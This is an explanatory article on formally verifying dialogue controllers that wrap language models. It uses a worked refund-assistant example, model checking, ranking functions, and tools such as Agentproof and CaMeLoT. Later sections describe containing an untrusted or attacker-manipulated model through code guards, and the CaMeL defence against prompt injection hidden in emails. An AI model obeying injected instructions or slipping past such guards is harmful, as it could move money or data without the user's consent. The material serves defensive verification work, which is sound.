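# Formal verification of conversational state machines built around language models

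## What is a conversational state machine, and what does it mean to verify one?

A conversational state machine is a program that runs a dialogue as a set of named steps, called states, with fixed rules for moving from one to another. Telephone menus work this way, and so did many customer-service chatbots before language models. A language model is a neural network that generates text, and many builders now place one inside such a program because it can handle free-form messages that keyword rules cannot. Formally verifying a system means proving mathematically that it obeys a stated rule in every case, including untested ones. Methods for verifying the fixed rules of a dialogue program are old and well understood. The language model is harder to verify because its output can change from one run to the next, and nobody can reliably predict its answers from its internal parameters.

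### The controller and the language model

The controller is the ordinary code in such a system. It holds the state, which is the name of the current step plus any facts the code has recorded so far, such as an account number. A transition is a move from one state to another, and a guard is a condition that must hold before that move. *A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (2026) lists much the same parts, along with intents, which are the kinds of message a user might send. Its example is a gym assistant with four states, only one of which uses a language model, to handle questions that fit nowhere else. Other designs call the language model at almost every step. According to *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), state machines controlled dialogue systems long before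 language models, and builders are now bringing them back as scaffolding.

A controller can use the language model to interpret a message, fill in data, choose a transition, request a tool (an outside program, such as a payment service) or write a reply. A label, an order number, a proposed transition or a tool request goes back to the controller's code, which checks it against a guard before it can change the state or move money. The reply goes to the customer's screen, and the controller reads nothing from it. A reply can therefore describe a refund that never happened even when the recorded state is correct.

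Replies do have indirect effects. The customer reacts to them, and an old reply can influence the next answer if the controller pastes the earlier conversation into the next prompt. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) therefore count the conversation history, retrieved documents, available tools and the outside world as parts of an agent's state. A controller's own state is far smaller, which makes an exhaustive check feasible.

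*CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this kind, a medical assistant that completed more than 55,000 dialogues in two months on a national hospital platform. Its controller has six dialogue contexts, among them Information Collection and Emergency, and separate classifiers signal when to move between them. The emergency detector, which combines a language model's opinion with conventional text statistics, caught 49% of the emergencies in tests. Even a correctly coded transition into Emergency would therefore not fire for about half of the patients who needed it.

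### Why builders add a controller

Most builders seem to prioritize control. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 case studies followed workflows that developers had defined in advance, and 68% of the deployed agents in the survey ran fewer than ten steps before a human had to intervene. Interviewees attributed this to controllability and expert oversight. There is limited evidence on whether a controller also improves the conversation.

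The most direct comparison comes from a South Korean hospital. *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, Journal of Medical Internet Research, August 2026) compares three chatbots for cancer patients who look after their own PICC, a long-term catheter in a vein of the arm. All three used the same version of GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers had trained further on about 300 pairs of messages about catheter care. The first was the model alone. The second also looked up passages in the hospital's educational material before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The third had retrieval plus a controller made of 30 small state machines, with 130 states and 72 yes-or-no branches in total, which encoded the hospital's consultation protocol. For example, if a patient reports fever, the protocol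 is to ask for the temperature and send anyone above 38°C to get medical attention immediately.

The language model picks the state machine by returning an identifier and a confidence score. If the score is 0.8 or higher, the controller starts the matching machine. Otherwise the question goes to plain retrieval and no state machine runs, so a proof about the 30 machines would not cover those conversations.

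Three nurses, each with at least ten years' experience of catheter care, read the answers to 43 questions without knowing which design had produced each answer. On 34 questions (79%), at least two of them preferred the version with state machines. It beat each of the other two versions by a statistically significant margin, and those two did not differ significantly from each other. Agreement among the nurses was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.75). They rated the version with state machines less efficient than the language model alone (3.33 against 4.00 out of 5), and one nurse complained of a long exchange that produced only contact details.

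That is encouraging, but the panel was small and included no patients, and Lee and colleagues concede that the longer, multi-turn answers may have revealed which version used state machines. Two oncology nurses wrote the scenarios that the state machines follow, so the panel may have preferred that version as much for the nurses' advice as for its control of the dialogue.

A randomised trial gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) gave 66 Farsi speakers one of three self-help therapy chatbots for eight days. Users of the version with a 12-state controller rated it more natural (3.96 out of 5, against 3.04 and 3.21 for the other two), but differences in trust, empathy, satisfaction and off-topic replies were not significant. That version also had a long-term memory and a personalised choice of exercises, so even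 the gain in naturalness may not be due to the state machine. Neither team counted how often a chatbot broke its rules. A controller is attractive for verification because it puts the rules into code that is small enough to analyse.

### A refund assistant in seven states

Consider an online shop whose assistant handles refunds. Its controller has seven states.

| State | What happens | Where the conversation can go next |
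|---|---|---|
| Start | Code looks up the customer's account number in the account database | Account found: Identify. Not found: Handoff |
| Identify | Code compares the customer's passcode with the database and, on a match, records "identity checked" | Match: Collect. No match: Handoff |
| Collect | The language model extracts an order number and an amount; code checks that the order belongs to this account and that the amount is no more than the customer paid | Both checks pass: Confirm. Something missing or wrong: Collect again. Language model reports a request for a person: Handoff |
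| Confirm | The assistant reads the refund back; the language model classifies the customer's answer as yes, no or unclear; on yes, code records "confirmed" | Yes: Refund. No: Collect. Unclear: Confirm again |
| Refund | Code calls the payment tool and, on success, records "refund paid" | Success: End. Error: Handoff |
| Handoff | Code passes the conversation to a human | End |
| End | Code closes the conversation | Nowhere |

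The language model may word the replies in any state, but it affects the conversation's course only in Collect and Confirm. It has no access to the payment tool, but the values it returns can still cause harm, for example if it extracts the wrong one of a customer's two orders or reads "yes, but not that one" as a yes.

### Traces and rules

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about the conversation that can appear in a rule. The refund assistant records "identity checked", "confirmed" and "refund paid". Each starts false and stays true once the code records it. "Confirmed" means that the language model returned yes, which is not quite the same as the customer having agreed. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and events in one conversation. In the trace Start, Identify, Collect, Collect, Confirm, Refund, End, the customer needed two attempts to give a usable order number and amount.

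Temporal logic provides the terms for time needed to state rules about traces. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis write "always" as G, "eventually" as F and "until" as U.

G *p* means that *p* holds at every moment. The refund assistant must never pay someone whose identity it has not checked:

G (refund paid → identity checked)

F *p* means that *p* holds at some moment, now or later. Every conversation should come to a close:

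F (End)

*p* U *q* means that *q* holds at some moment and that *p* holds at every moment before it. No money should move until the customer has agreed:

(¬ refund paid) U confirmed

The identity rule is a safety property, a rule that some bad event never happens. Once a log shows a payment with no identity check, the rule has been violated, and no later event can undo the violation. The closing rule is a liveness property, a rule that some good event eventually happens. A conversation that has spent forty turns in Collect has not violated it, because the next turn might leave that state.

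Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property when every sequence it can produce belongs to the set, and to verify the program is to establish exactly that. Write σ for an infinite sequence, σᵢ for its first *i* states, α for any finite opening and β for any infinite continuation. Then

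- *P* is a safety property if, whenever σ ∉ *P*, there is some *i* for which σᵢβ ∉ *P* for every β;
- *P* is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β for which αβ ∈ *P*.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The confirmation rule uses "until", so it both forbids payment before the customer says yes (safety) and requires the customer to say yes eventually (liveness). A customer who fails the identity check never reaches the confirmation step, so that conversation breaks the rule even though the assistant did nothing wrong. The shop wants only the safety part, which logicians call "weak until" and write as W: (¬ refund paid) W confirmed.

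Real conversations end, so their logs are finite traces. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines safety over finite traces because an agent's plan is a finite list of actions. Its example of an ordering rule, that authentication must precede data access, has the same form as the shop's identity rule. Under finite-trace logic, a rule that something must "eventually" happen may remain undecided while the conversation is running, but it gets a definite verdict once the log is complete. If the customer closed the window in Collect and the log ends there, the closing rule failed.

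### Searching every behaviour

Model checking is an automatic search of all behaviours of a formal model for one that breaks a property. The model describes the system mathematically as a finite set of states, the transitions between them, and a label on each state listing the propositions true there. According to Clarke and colleagues, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France independently founded the field in 1981. Before then, people verified programs by writing proofs by hand, which worked for small programs but scaled badly.

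For the refund assistant, the search is small enough to do on paper. If we leave out the order numbers, amounts and wording, and keep only the seven states and three recorded facts, there are 7 × 2³ = 56 combinations. The search begins at Start with nothing recorded and follows every transition, then every transition from each combination it reaches. At Confirm, it follows all three of the language model's possible answers (yes, no and unclear), which amounts to assuming that the model may return any value its interface allows. After reaching twelve combinations, the search finds nothing new and stops. "Refund paid" is true in only one of them, End with all three facts recorded, so the identity rule holds. The weak form of the confirmation rule also holds, because the only way into Refund is through a recorded yes.

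The closing rule fails because a customer can stay in Collect forever. The checker reports a counterexample, a trace that breaks the rule: Start, Identify, Collect, Collect, and so on forever. The shop could repair this with a counter that forces a handoff after, say, twenty turns. The formal model would then have to track the counter too, which increases the number of combinations. Clarke and colleagues call the general problem state explosion. A system of *n* components with *m* states each can have *m*ⁿ joint states. They estimate that a checker that lists states one by one may handle about a million. Larger systems need compact encodings or a formal model that omits more detail.

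A test, by contrast, runs the program on one chosen conversation. Suppose a developer adds a shortcut from Collect straight to Refund for amounts under ten euros. A tester who tries only larger refunds will never see the error, whereas the search must follow the new transition and will return Start, Identify, Collect, Refund, End as a counterexample. A passed test also proves less than usual when the program contains a language model, because the same message may get a different answer next time. The proof covers every behaviour of the formal model, but a person or a tool has to have written that model correctly.

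Cruder searches are also useful. Shaposhnikov and colleagues store their state machine in memory as a graph so that developers can build tools to look for unreachable states, redundant loops and conflicting transition conditions.

### Choices and random events

Some branches in a formal model are choices with no assigned probability, such as what the customer types. Others are random events whose probabilities someone could in principle estimate, such as the language model's answer to a given prompt. A checker can also treat a random event as a choice, as the search above did with yes, no and unclear. This discards information about likelihood, but if the proof succeeds, the rule holds whatever the probabilities are.

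The reverse substitution is riskier. Suppose the language model misreads one refusal in a thousand as a yes. That average may be a fair summary for customers who phrase their refusals in the usual variety of ways, but it doesn't apply to a customer who has found a phrase that the language model always misreads and can use it every time. Calculating how often something goes wrong requires a formal model with probabilities, such as a Markov chain, in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the present state.

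### Where the randomness comes from

Sampling is the most familiar source. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It gives each possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a support agent's possible next tokens are "look up the order", "escalate", "ask for clarification" and "deny", with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At *T* = 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At *T* = 0.5, the probability of "look up the order" rises to 0.869. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains it. At *T* = 1, the agent looks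 up the order if the number is below 0.637 and escalates if it is between 0.637 and 0.839.

On a hosted service, setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed may not remove this variation, because the token scores themselves can vary. At temperature zero the software normally takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, and a fixed seed makes the sequence of draws the same each time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes the belief that these two settings together are enough as a common assumption.

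Hydari and Iqbal, drawing on work by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, explain how one customer's scores can depend on who else is using the service. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can determine the order of the additions. The Thinking Machines Lab post, quoted by Willison (2025), calls this variation in load the primary reason nearly all hosted language models give unrepeatable output, and adds that the problem is not specific to graphics processors. Experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also suggest that spreading the work over more graphics processors makes the leading token's probability less stable.

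The shifts are tiny and usually change nothing. But if two tokens are almost tied at temperature zero, a shift can swap their order, and every later token then follows from different text. The same can happen when sampling with a fixed seed. In the toy example, a draw of 0.6365 selects "look up the order". If the boundary moves from 0.637 to 0.636, the same draw selects "escalate".

Engineers can remove this source of variation on servers they run themselves. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, can produce repeatable output even above temperature zero, with an average slowdown of 34%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact repeatability as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, and points to a newer method that slows only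 the requests that need repeatable output.

Developers who use a language model through a provider's API have less control over its randomness than those who run their own. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports the setting, and the service ignores any temperature a caller sends without returning an error.

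Version changes are the remaining source of variation. Sampling and server load make the output vary while the learned parameters stay the same, whereas an update can replace the parameters. Cohere's *predictable outputs* documentation page recommends a seed for repeatable results but cautions that internal updates may invalidate it. Any probability the shop measured before such an update may be wrong afterward.

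Perfect repeatability would make a failed conversation easy to replay, which helps in finding faults, but it would not let the shop predict how the language model will classify a new message. A model that always classifies the same message the same way may still classify "Yes please" as yes and "go on then" as unclear.

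## What can be proved if the language model may answer anything?

The arbitrary-output assumption allows the language model to return any value its interface permits at every call. Proving a safety property of the refund assistant under this assumption does not require predicting how the model will classify the next message. The property holds however accurate the model is, and it still holds if the model is updated or manipulated by an attacker.

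### Assuming nothing about the answer

Verification tools have long had a command for this, called "havoc". In Boogie, a language that several program verifiers use internally, `havoc x` gives the variable *x* any value of its declared type (*Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers*, 2024). *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for verification problems, calls all such choices "demonic", meaning that a verifier has to consider every possible one. The earlier search treated the three possible answers in Confirm this way.

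The reasoning behind the assumption is short. Let *O* be the set of values the interface allows and *M* any language model. However *M* works, each call returns some member of *O*, and the formal model has a transition for every member of *O*. Every conversation that the controller can have with *M* is therefore also a trace of the formal model:

Traces(controller with *M*) ⊆ Traces(controller with havoc)

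If every trace on the right obeys a rule, so does every trace on the left. The proof requires no assumption about how *M* chooses, so the choice may depend on the whole conversation, server load or an attacker's instructions.

Several recent papers on AI agents rely on this argument. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, describes the language model as an "adversarial non-deterministic oracle" and assumes only one thing about it, that the surrounding program can intercept every tool request before it takes effect. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) combines language model outputs, random numbers, timestamps and the decisions of human staff into one arbitrary sequence, so a theorem about every such sequence covers all of them.

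The assumption still has two requirements. First, some code must turn the language model's text into a member of *O*. If the call in Confirm returns a paragraph about the weather, the controller has to treat it as "unclear", or the running program will do something that the formal model does not include. Second, the language model must have no other way to act. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves that an agent's control loop obeys a policy for every action the language model might return, calls this second requirement effect exclusivity. A refund assistant whose language model also had direct access to the payment tool would violate it. The search does not check whether the deployed code meets these requirements.

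Rules that depend on the language model being right cannot be proved. For example, the shop cannot prove that a recorded yes always matches what the customer meant. It could prove that the assistant never announces an unpaid refund only if fixed templates replaced the language model's own wording.

The argument also does not prove that the real system can reach a good outcome, because only rules about every trace carry over from the formal model. The formal model contains traces that end in a refund, but a language model that always returns "unclear" will never produce one.

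### The refund assistant with a retry counter

The formal model for this example combines the seven states with the "identity checked" flag and a retry counter that runs from 0 to 3, giving at most 7 × 2 × 4 = 56 combinations. The counter rises by one when the conversation repeats Collect, repeats Confirm, or goes back from Confirm to Collect after a "no". Once it reaches 3, it stays there. For now, the controller records the count but doesn't use it.

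"No refund before identity is checked" rules out four of the 56 combinations, one for each value of the counter when the state is Refund and the flag is false. The code calls the payment tool in Refund, so reaching that state with the flag false already violates the property.

The search works as before, taking combinations in the order in which it finds them, and stops after 24:

| State | Identity checked | Counter | Combinations |
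|---|---|---|---|
| Start, Identify, Handoff, End | No | 0 | 4 |
| Collect, Confirm, Refund, Handoff, End | Yes | 0 to 3 | 20 |

The search reaches none of the four forbidden combinations, so the rule holds whatever the language model returns. Twenty-four steps can cover infinitely many conversations because the search treats all conversations that arrive at the same combination as one. Listing sequences individually takes far more computation. Metere, whose method lists them, counts 11⁸ (about 210 million) possible sequences of eight tool requests with eleven possible outcomes each.

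Suppose a developer notices that returning customers usually want a refund for their latest order. The developer adds a shortcut from Start to Confirm, with the order number and amount already filled in. It works well in a demonstration, where the person typing is the real customer.

The search reaches Confirm with the flag false, follows the answer "yes" to Refund with the flag still false, and reports the counterexample Start, Confirm, Refund. Because the search always expands the oldest combination first, this counterexample is guaranteed to be as short as any other. Anyone who knew a returning customer's account number could trigger a refund by saying yes, even if the language model interpreted that answer correctly.

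Adding a line to the prompt that tells the language model to check identity first would not change the result, because an arbitrary language model may ignore it, so the repair has to be a guard in code. A guard on the shortcut itself would never let anyone through, because the flag is always false at Start. The developer instead guards every entry to Refund, so that the controller sends the conversation to Identify if the flag is false. The search now reaches 40 combinations, and again none of them is one of the forbidden four. The same guard will catch any other faulty shortcut into Confirm added later.

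The repaired version still describes a purchase to someone who has supplied only an account number, because Confirm reads the refund back to the customer. The proof is correct, but its rule covers only refunds, so the privacy problem remains. A second rule, that the conversation never enters Confirm before the identity check, fails after a single transition. The simplest fix is to delete the shortcut and keep the guard, which brings the total back to 24.

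### Making every conversation end

The closing rule, F (End), still fails. In the earlier counterexample, the customer never gave a usable order number, but the language model alone can cause the same failure by returning "unclear" every time the customer clearly answers "yes". To check a rule of this kind, the search looks for a reachable loop that avoids End. Here it finds a path that goes through Start, Identify and Collect, then repeats Confirm forever.

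If every attempt had at least a 1% chance of success, whatever had happened before, the probability of an endless loop would be zero. The arbitrary-output assumption doesn't guarantee such a minimum, and a real language model may not have one either. For example, a model that always classifies "go on then" as unclear will never understand a customer who keeps repeating it.

The counter fixes this once the controller acts on it. A new guard allows a repeat only if the counter is below 3, and otherwise sends the conversation to Handoff. To prove that every conversation now ends, assign each combination a whole number that falls with every transition. Computer scientists call this a ranking function. With *r* as the value of the counter, the following one works:

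| State | Rank |
|---|---|
| Start | 12 |
| Identify | 11 |
| Collect | 10 − 2*r* |
| Confirm | 9 − 2*r* |
| Refund | 2 |
| Handoff | 1 |
| End | 0 |

The transition that needs checking is a "no" at Confirm, because it sends the conversation back to Collect. It also raises the counter *r* by one, so the rank still falls, from 9 − 2*r* to 10 − 2(*r* + 1) = 8 − 2*r*. An "unclear" lowers the rank by two. The rank starts at 12 and cannot go below zero, so every conversation reaches End within twelve transitions. In the longest conversation, the customer says no three times and then yes, and the payment tool then fails.

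All the loops share one counter because separate counters that reset could let the conversation run forever. If Collect and Confirm each had a counter that limited consecutive repeats and reset whenever the conversation left the state, the language model could alternate endlessly between returning a valid order and returning "no". Neither state would occur twice in a row, so neither counter would rise. A separate counter for each of the three kinds of repeat would work if none of them ever reset, but the formal model would grow to 7 × 2 × 4³ = 896 possible combinations. The shared counter allows customers fewer repeats, since one who needs a single repeat of each kind has none left.

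*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has a more general version of this device. Its interpreter for agent programs, which the researchers verified in the proof language Lean, has a step budget ("fuel") that limits how long it can run.

The ranking argument counts transitions, not elapsed time. The formal model assumes that something always happens next, but the controller is left waiting in one state if the customer closes the window or a call to the language model never returns. The code therefore needs a timeout, which the formal model can treat as another "unclear".

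### Why the search raises false alarms

The formal model contains every trace of the real system, and usually some that the real system cannot produce. A violation that the search finds in one of these extra traces is a false alarm.

Missing detail is a common cause of false alarms. Suppose code in Collect sends refunds above €500 to a human, while an old branch in Refund still charges refunds above €500 to a reserve account. The shop wants to prove that the assistant never touches that account. The 56-combination model leaves out the amount, so each test can go either way, and the same refund can count as small in Collect and large in Refund. The checker then reports a violation that the code cannot produce. Adding the fact "amount above €500" to the model makes the two tests agree and removes the alarm, but doubles the possible combinations to 112.

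Other alarms occur only if the language model gives an odd answer. For example, a rule might say that the assistant must never read back a refund the customer has just refused. The search finds a violation in which the language model extracts the same order again. That may never have happened in testing, but nobody can prove that it never will, so the shop can't dismiss the alarm as false, as it could the one about the reserve account. The alarm shows that whether the rule holds depends entirely on what the language model extracts. Having the code compare each new order with the refused one would remove that dependence.

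### Combining the flow graph with a rule

In the 56-combination example, the identity flag was part of the formal model. A more general method keeps the flow graph (the states and transitions) separate from the rule and combines them automatically.

The rule becomes a deterministic finite automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time and stores only what is needed to check the rule. The automaton for the identity rule needs three states and starts in Unchecked. A successful identity check moves it to Checked, after which no event can break the rule. A refund in Unchecked moves it to Violated, where it stays.

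The product of the two is a new graph whose nodes are pairs, each made of a state of the conversation and a state of the automaton. With seven states in one and three in the other, there are at most 21 pairs. The search begins at (Start, Unchecked). At each step it follows a transition in the flow graph and passes the resulting event to the automaton. If it can reach a pair that contains Violated, some path through the flow graph breaks the rule. The faulty shortcut gives

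(Start, Unchecked) → (Confirm, Unchecked) → (Refund, Violated)

If no such pair is reachable, every path satisfies the rule. The developer can add or change rules without changing the flow graph. Checking ten rules one after another takes less computation than merging them into one automaton, because merging multiplies their sizes.

Checking rules such as "the conversation eventually ends" requires a Büchi automaton, which accepts or rejects infinite traces, and a search for loops instead of a single bad pair. *AgentVerify* (2026) describes this construction for agents, with free choices that stand for whatever the language model might do. Its experiment is much weaker, because it checks recorded traces from 15 synthetic scenarios, which contain only the choices the language model happened to make. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as being at high risk of bias.

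### Taking the graph from the code

Model checking of chatbots predates the current wave of language model agents. *A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows* (Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo, 2023) argued that testing could not feasibly cover all the branches of a context-oriented chatbot. It provided templates for describing a flow in the model checker Uppaal and mapped the parts of a chatbot to the parts of a Uppaal model. A few chatbot developers tried the method and found it helpful for prototyping, refining requirements and revealing branching logic that they could reuse. Their feedback suggests that the method was usable, but it doesn't show how many faults the method finds. The developer also had to build the formal model separately from the chatbot.

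*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. Many agent programs now use a framework, a library in which the developer declares the steps and the permitted transitions. Agentproof reads this structure from four frameworks and converts it into one kind of graph. LangGraph declares steps and transitions explicitly, so the conversion is fairly direct. CrewAI provides a list of tasks and a mode (sequential or hierarchical) that determines their order. In AutoGen, the agents' speaking order defines the graph. Google ADK nests agents inside one another, so the tool has to flatten them. For comparison, Xavier and colleagues estimate that describing an eight-step email workflow by hand for the model checker SPIN takes about 60 lines.

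Agentproof then runs six structural checks:

| Check | The graph passes if |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | The entry leads to every exit |
| Reverse reachability | Every step the entry leads to has some path to an exit |
| Dead ends | Every step except an exit has a next step |
| Router shape | Every transition out of a routing step has the label "conditional" |
| Human gate | The graph contains a human step |
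| Tool declaration | Every tool step lists its tools |

Reverse reachability is weaker than the closing rule. The refund assistant passes this check even without the retry guard, because a path from Collect to End exists even if the conversation never takes it. The check does catch worse faults, such as a brainstorming workflow in the benchmark whose agents take turns in a loop with no exit.

The human gate has a stricter optional form, which requires every path to a sensitive tool to pass through a human step. One can check this by deleting the human steps and seeing whether the entry still leads to the tool. The same method works for the identity rule. With Identify deleted from the refund assistant, Start leads only to Handoff and End, so no path to a refund avoids the identity check. If the faulty shortcut is added, the path from Start through Confirm to Refund remains after the deletion,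 so a customer could reach a refund without being identified.

Agentproof has a small language with seven forms for rules about the order of events, and it checks those rules with the product construction. All 15 policies that Xavier and colleagues wrote fit the language, though they concede that, having designed both, they were unlikely to propose rules that didn't fit. One gap that matters for a shop is that the language has no direct form for "no refund before an identity check", because its "until" accepts only plain events and not their absence. A developer would have to tag every event other than a refund and write the rule using that tag.

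The sample policy "Deploy approval" is also weaker than its name implies. It requires an approval *after* each deployment. In the paper's automaton, the policy fails only if a second deployment arrives before the approval, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves is not a violation.

The team built the benchmark's 18 workflows, which have 5 to 12 steps each. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that nothing led to, one had mislabelled routing and one had an undeclared tool. Ten lacked a human gate when the team required one. The team included known bad patterns on purpose, so these rates don't describe deployed systems.

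The 55% should be interpreted cautiously even within the benchmark. Xavier and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 for the human-gate check, with one false positive. They exclude "arguable" findings from that calculation, so the ten findings must have been three clear faults, one false positive and six arguable cases.

A case in which the search outperformed testing is more persuasive. The team generated ten random traces for each workflow and also checked the graphs with the product construction. The construction found every problem with forbidden tools and missing follow-up steps that the traces had revealed, as well as one missing review that they had not.

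The structural checks are fast enough to be practical. They took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps, hundreds of times larger than any graph in the benchmark. False alarms may be a bigger practical concern. Agentproof treats every conditional transition as possible, as in the €500 example, so it can raise an alarm about a path the program cannot take. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

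### Checking a plan before it runs

Some agents have no fixed flow graph. The language model writes a new plan for each request, so each plan has to be checked before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read). In CaMeL, one language model receives only the trusted request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text such as emails. Ordinary code runs the plan and records where each value came from.

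CaMeLoT turns the plan into a state machine and passes it to the model checker nuXmv. It labels each state with the tool the plan calls there, the tools already called, and whether the arguments come from a trusted source. CaMeLoT always treats output from the second language model as untrusted, which applies the arbitrary-output assumption to data. In one example from the paper, a plan reads the messages in a channel, has the second language model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. A rule forbids sending messages to untrusted recipients, so nuXmv returns the path to the offending call. CaMeLoT describes this counterexample in plain language and prompts the planning language model for a corrected plan. This repeats until a plan passes or the repair limit is reached.

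Some information is not available before a plan runs. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies for tools that change something. The other six depend at least partly on facts that emerge only during execution, so CaMeL still has to check them then. CaMeLoT also ignores the conditions on branches and loops. It assumes that any loop may either repeat or exit, which keeps the state machine finite but can make the checker reject safe plans.

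Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with repair almost entirely switched off. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. The systems agreed on whether to allow or block 59 of the other 75. CaMeL alone blocked nine, mostly because of facts known only at run time. CaMeLoT alone blocked seven, which CaMeL completed as the user intended. Some of these seven are probably false alarms, since CaMeLoT marks data as untrusted whenever it cannot determine the source in advance.

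CaMeLoT can check rules about a whole plan, whereas CaMeL judges each tool call separately. To show this, the team wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as "confirm the host before isolating it" and "resolve or escalate every ticket". They then changed a safe plan in seven ways, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This is roughly as expected, because the team chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. The safe plan was a list of eight tool calls with no loops, so the test could not show how well CaMeLoT handles rules that require something to happen eventually when a loop may run forever in the formal model.

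A plan that does nothing satisfies every rule that only forbids things, so CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, such as "this plan must eventually update the password". A language model picks from a fixed set of rule types, and ordinary code translates its choice into logic. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85 of 97 tasks. In a separate test with 20 pairs of hand-written plans, the derived rules blocked every bad plan and accepted every good one.

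Six of those 20 cases used rules that require only that *some* path reach an action. Ignoring branch conditions can make such a rule pass falsely, because the path that satisfies it may be one the real plan can never take. For rules that cover every path, ignoring the conditions can cause a false alarm but not a false pass.

The experiments leave the repair step largely untested. The AgentDojo comparison allowed a repair only when a plan used an operation that CaMeLoT did not support, and most of the other tests used fixed plans. The results therefore do not show how often a counterexample leads the language model to a plan that is both safe and useful.

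## Does a proof about the diagram hold for the program that runs?

A proof about a state diagram applies to the running program only if the program never takes a step that the diagram lacks. The searches described so far do not check this. The program might take such a step if a developer adds a transition in code, lets the graph change at run time, or leaves a second way to call the payment service. The standard remedy is refinement, a separate proof that links the diagram to the code, but that proof still relies on unverified parts of the system.

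### How a diagram can be wrong

Agentproof extracts workflow graphs from agent frameworks, so its results depend on the accuracy of those graphs. Xavier and colleagues call an extracted graph correct if it contains exactly the program's steps and the transitions the program permits. For a safety property, an extra transition can only cause a false alarm, but a missing one can hide a real violation because the search never follows it.

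A developer can easily write a transition that the declared graph lacks. In LangGraph, a step can return a "Command" that names the next step, and LangChain's *How to combine control flow and state updates with Command* builds a graph this way with no declared transitions between its three steps. The developer lists the possible destinations in a type annotation so that LangGraph can draw them. If Collect in the refund assistant sometimes jumps straight to Refund, and the developer forgets to put Refund in the annotation, LangGraph will draw the safe diagram even though the program can pay without a yes.

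A Command also adds to a step's declared transitions instead of replacing them. A reply to juansanuy in the LangChain forum thread *Is Command on JS/TS langgraph?* explains that these transitions still run even when the step jumps to the end. If Confirm had a declared transition to Refund and returned a jump to End whenever the customer said no, the program would still pay the refund.

Agentproof can also mislabel steps. In LangGraph, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss a real approval step called "supervisor review" and could mistake an automatic email called "human notification" for human approval. In 27 tests, the extractors found every step and transition, but those tests used simple stand-ins for framework objects rather than real applications.

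Some frameworks also let a program add agents or change its transition rules during a conversation. The original proof does not cover the new graph, so the developer has to forbid such changes or repeat the check after each one.

Even a complete, fixed graph describes only what the controller does. Suppose the shop lets the language model run short scripts to work out delivery dates, and the same server keeps the payment key in a file. A script could read the key and call the payment service without the conversation entering the Refund state.

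### Matching the program step by step

A correct design does not guarantee correct code. Raft, a protocol that keeps data consistent across several servers, has a formal specification, yet Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes faults in programs that implement it. The specification covers the core protocol but leaves out details such as replacing a server.

Refinement is a proof that every step of a program matches a permitted step of a simpler formal model. For the refund assistant, this model needs only three facts: "identity checked", "confirmed" and "payment sent". It permits a payment when the first two are true and the third is false. The payment then makes the third true. The program's state also includes the order number, the amount, a half-built request and an open network connection.

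The proof uses a relation that pairs program states with model states. Here, two states form a pair if they agree on the three facts. The proof must then establish two things:

1. The program's starting state and the model's starting state form a pair.
2. If program state *s* and model state *m* form a pair, and the program can move from *s* to *s*′, then the model can reach some *m*′ that forms a pair with *s*′, either by a permitted step or by staying where it is.

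The payment call, a single transition in the diagram, becomes several steps in the program:

| Step of the program | Matching step of the formal model |
|---|---|
| Build a request from the order number and amount | None |
| Send the request to the payment service | Pay |
| Receive "success" and record "refund paid" | None |
| Move to End | None |

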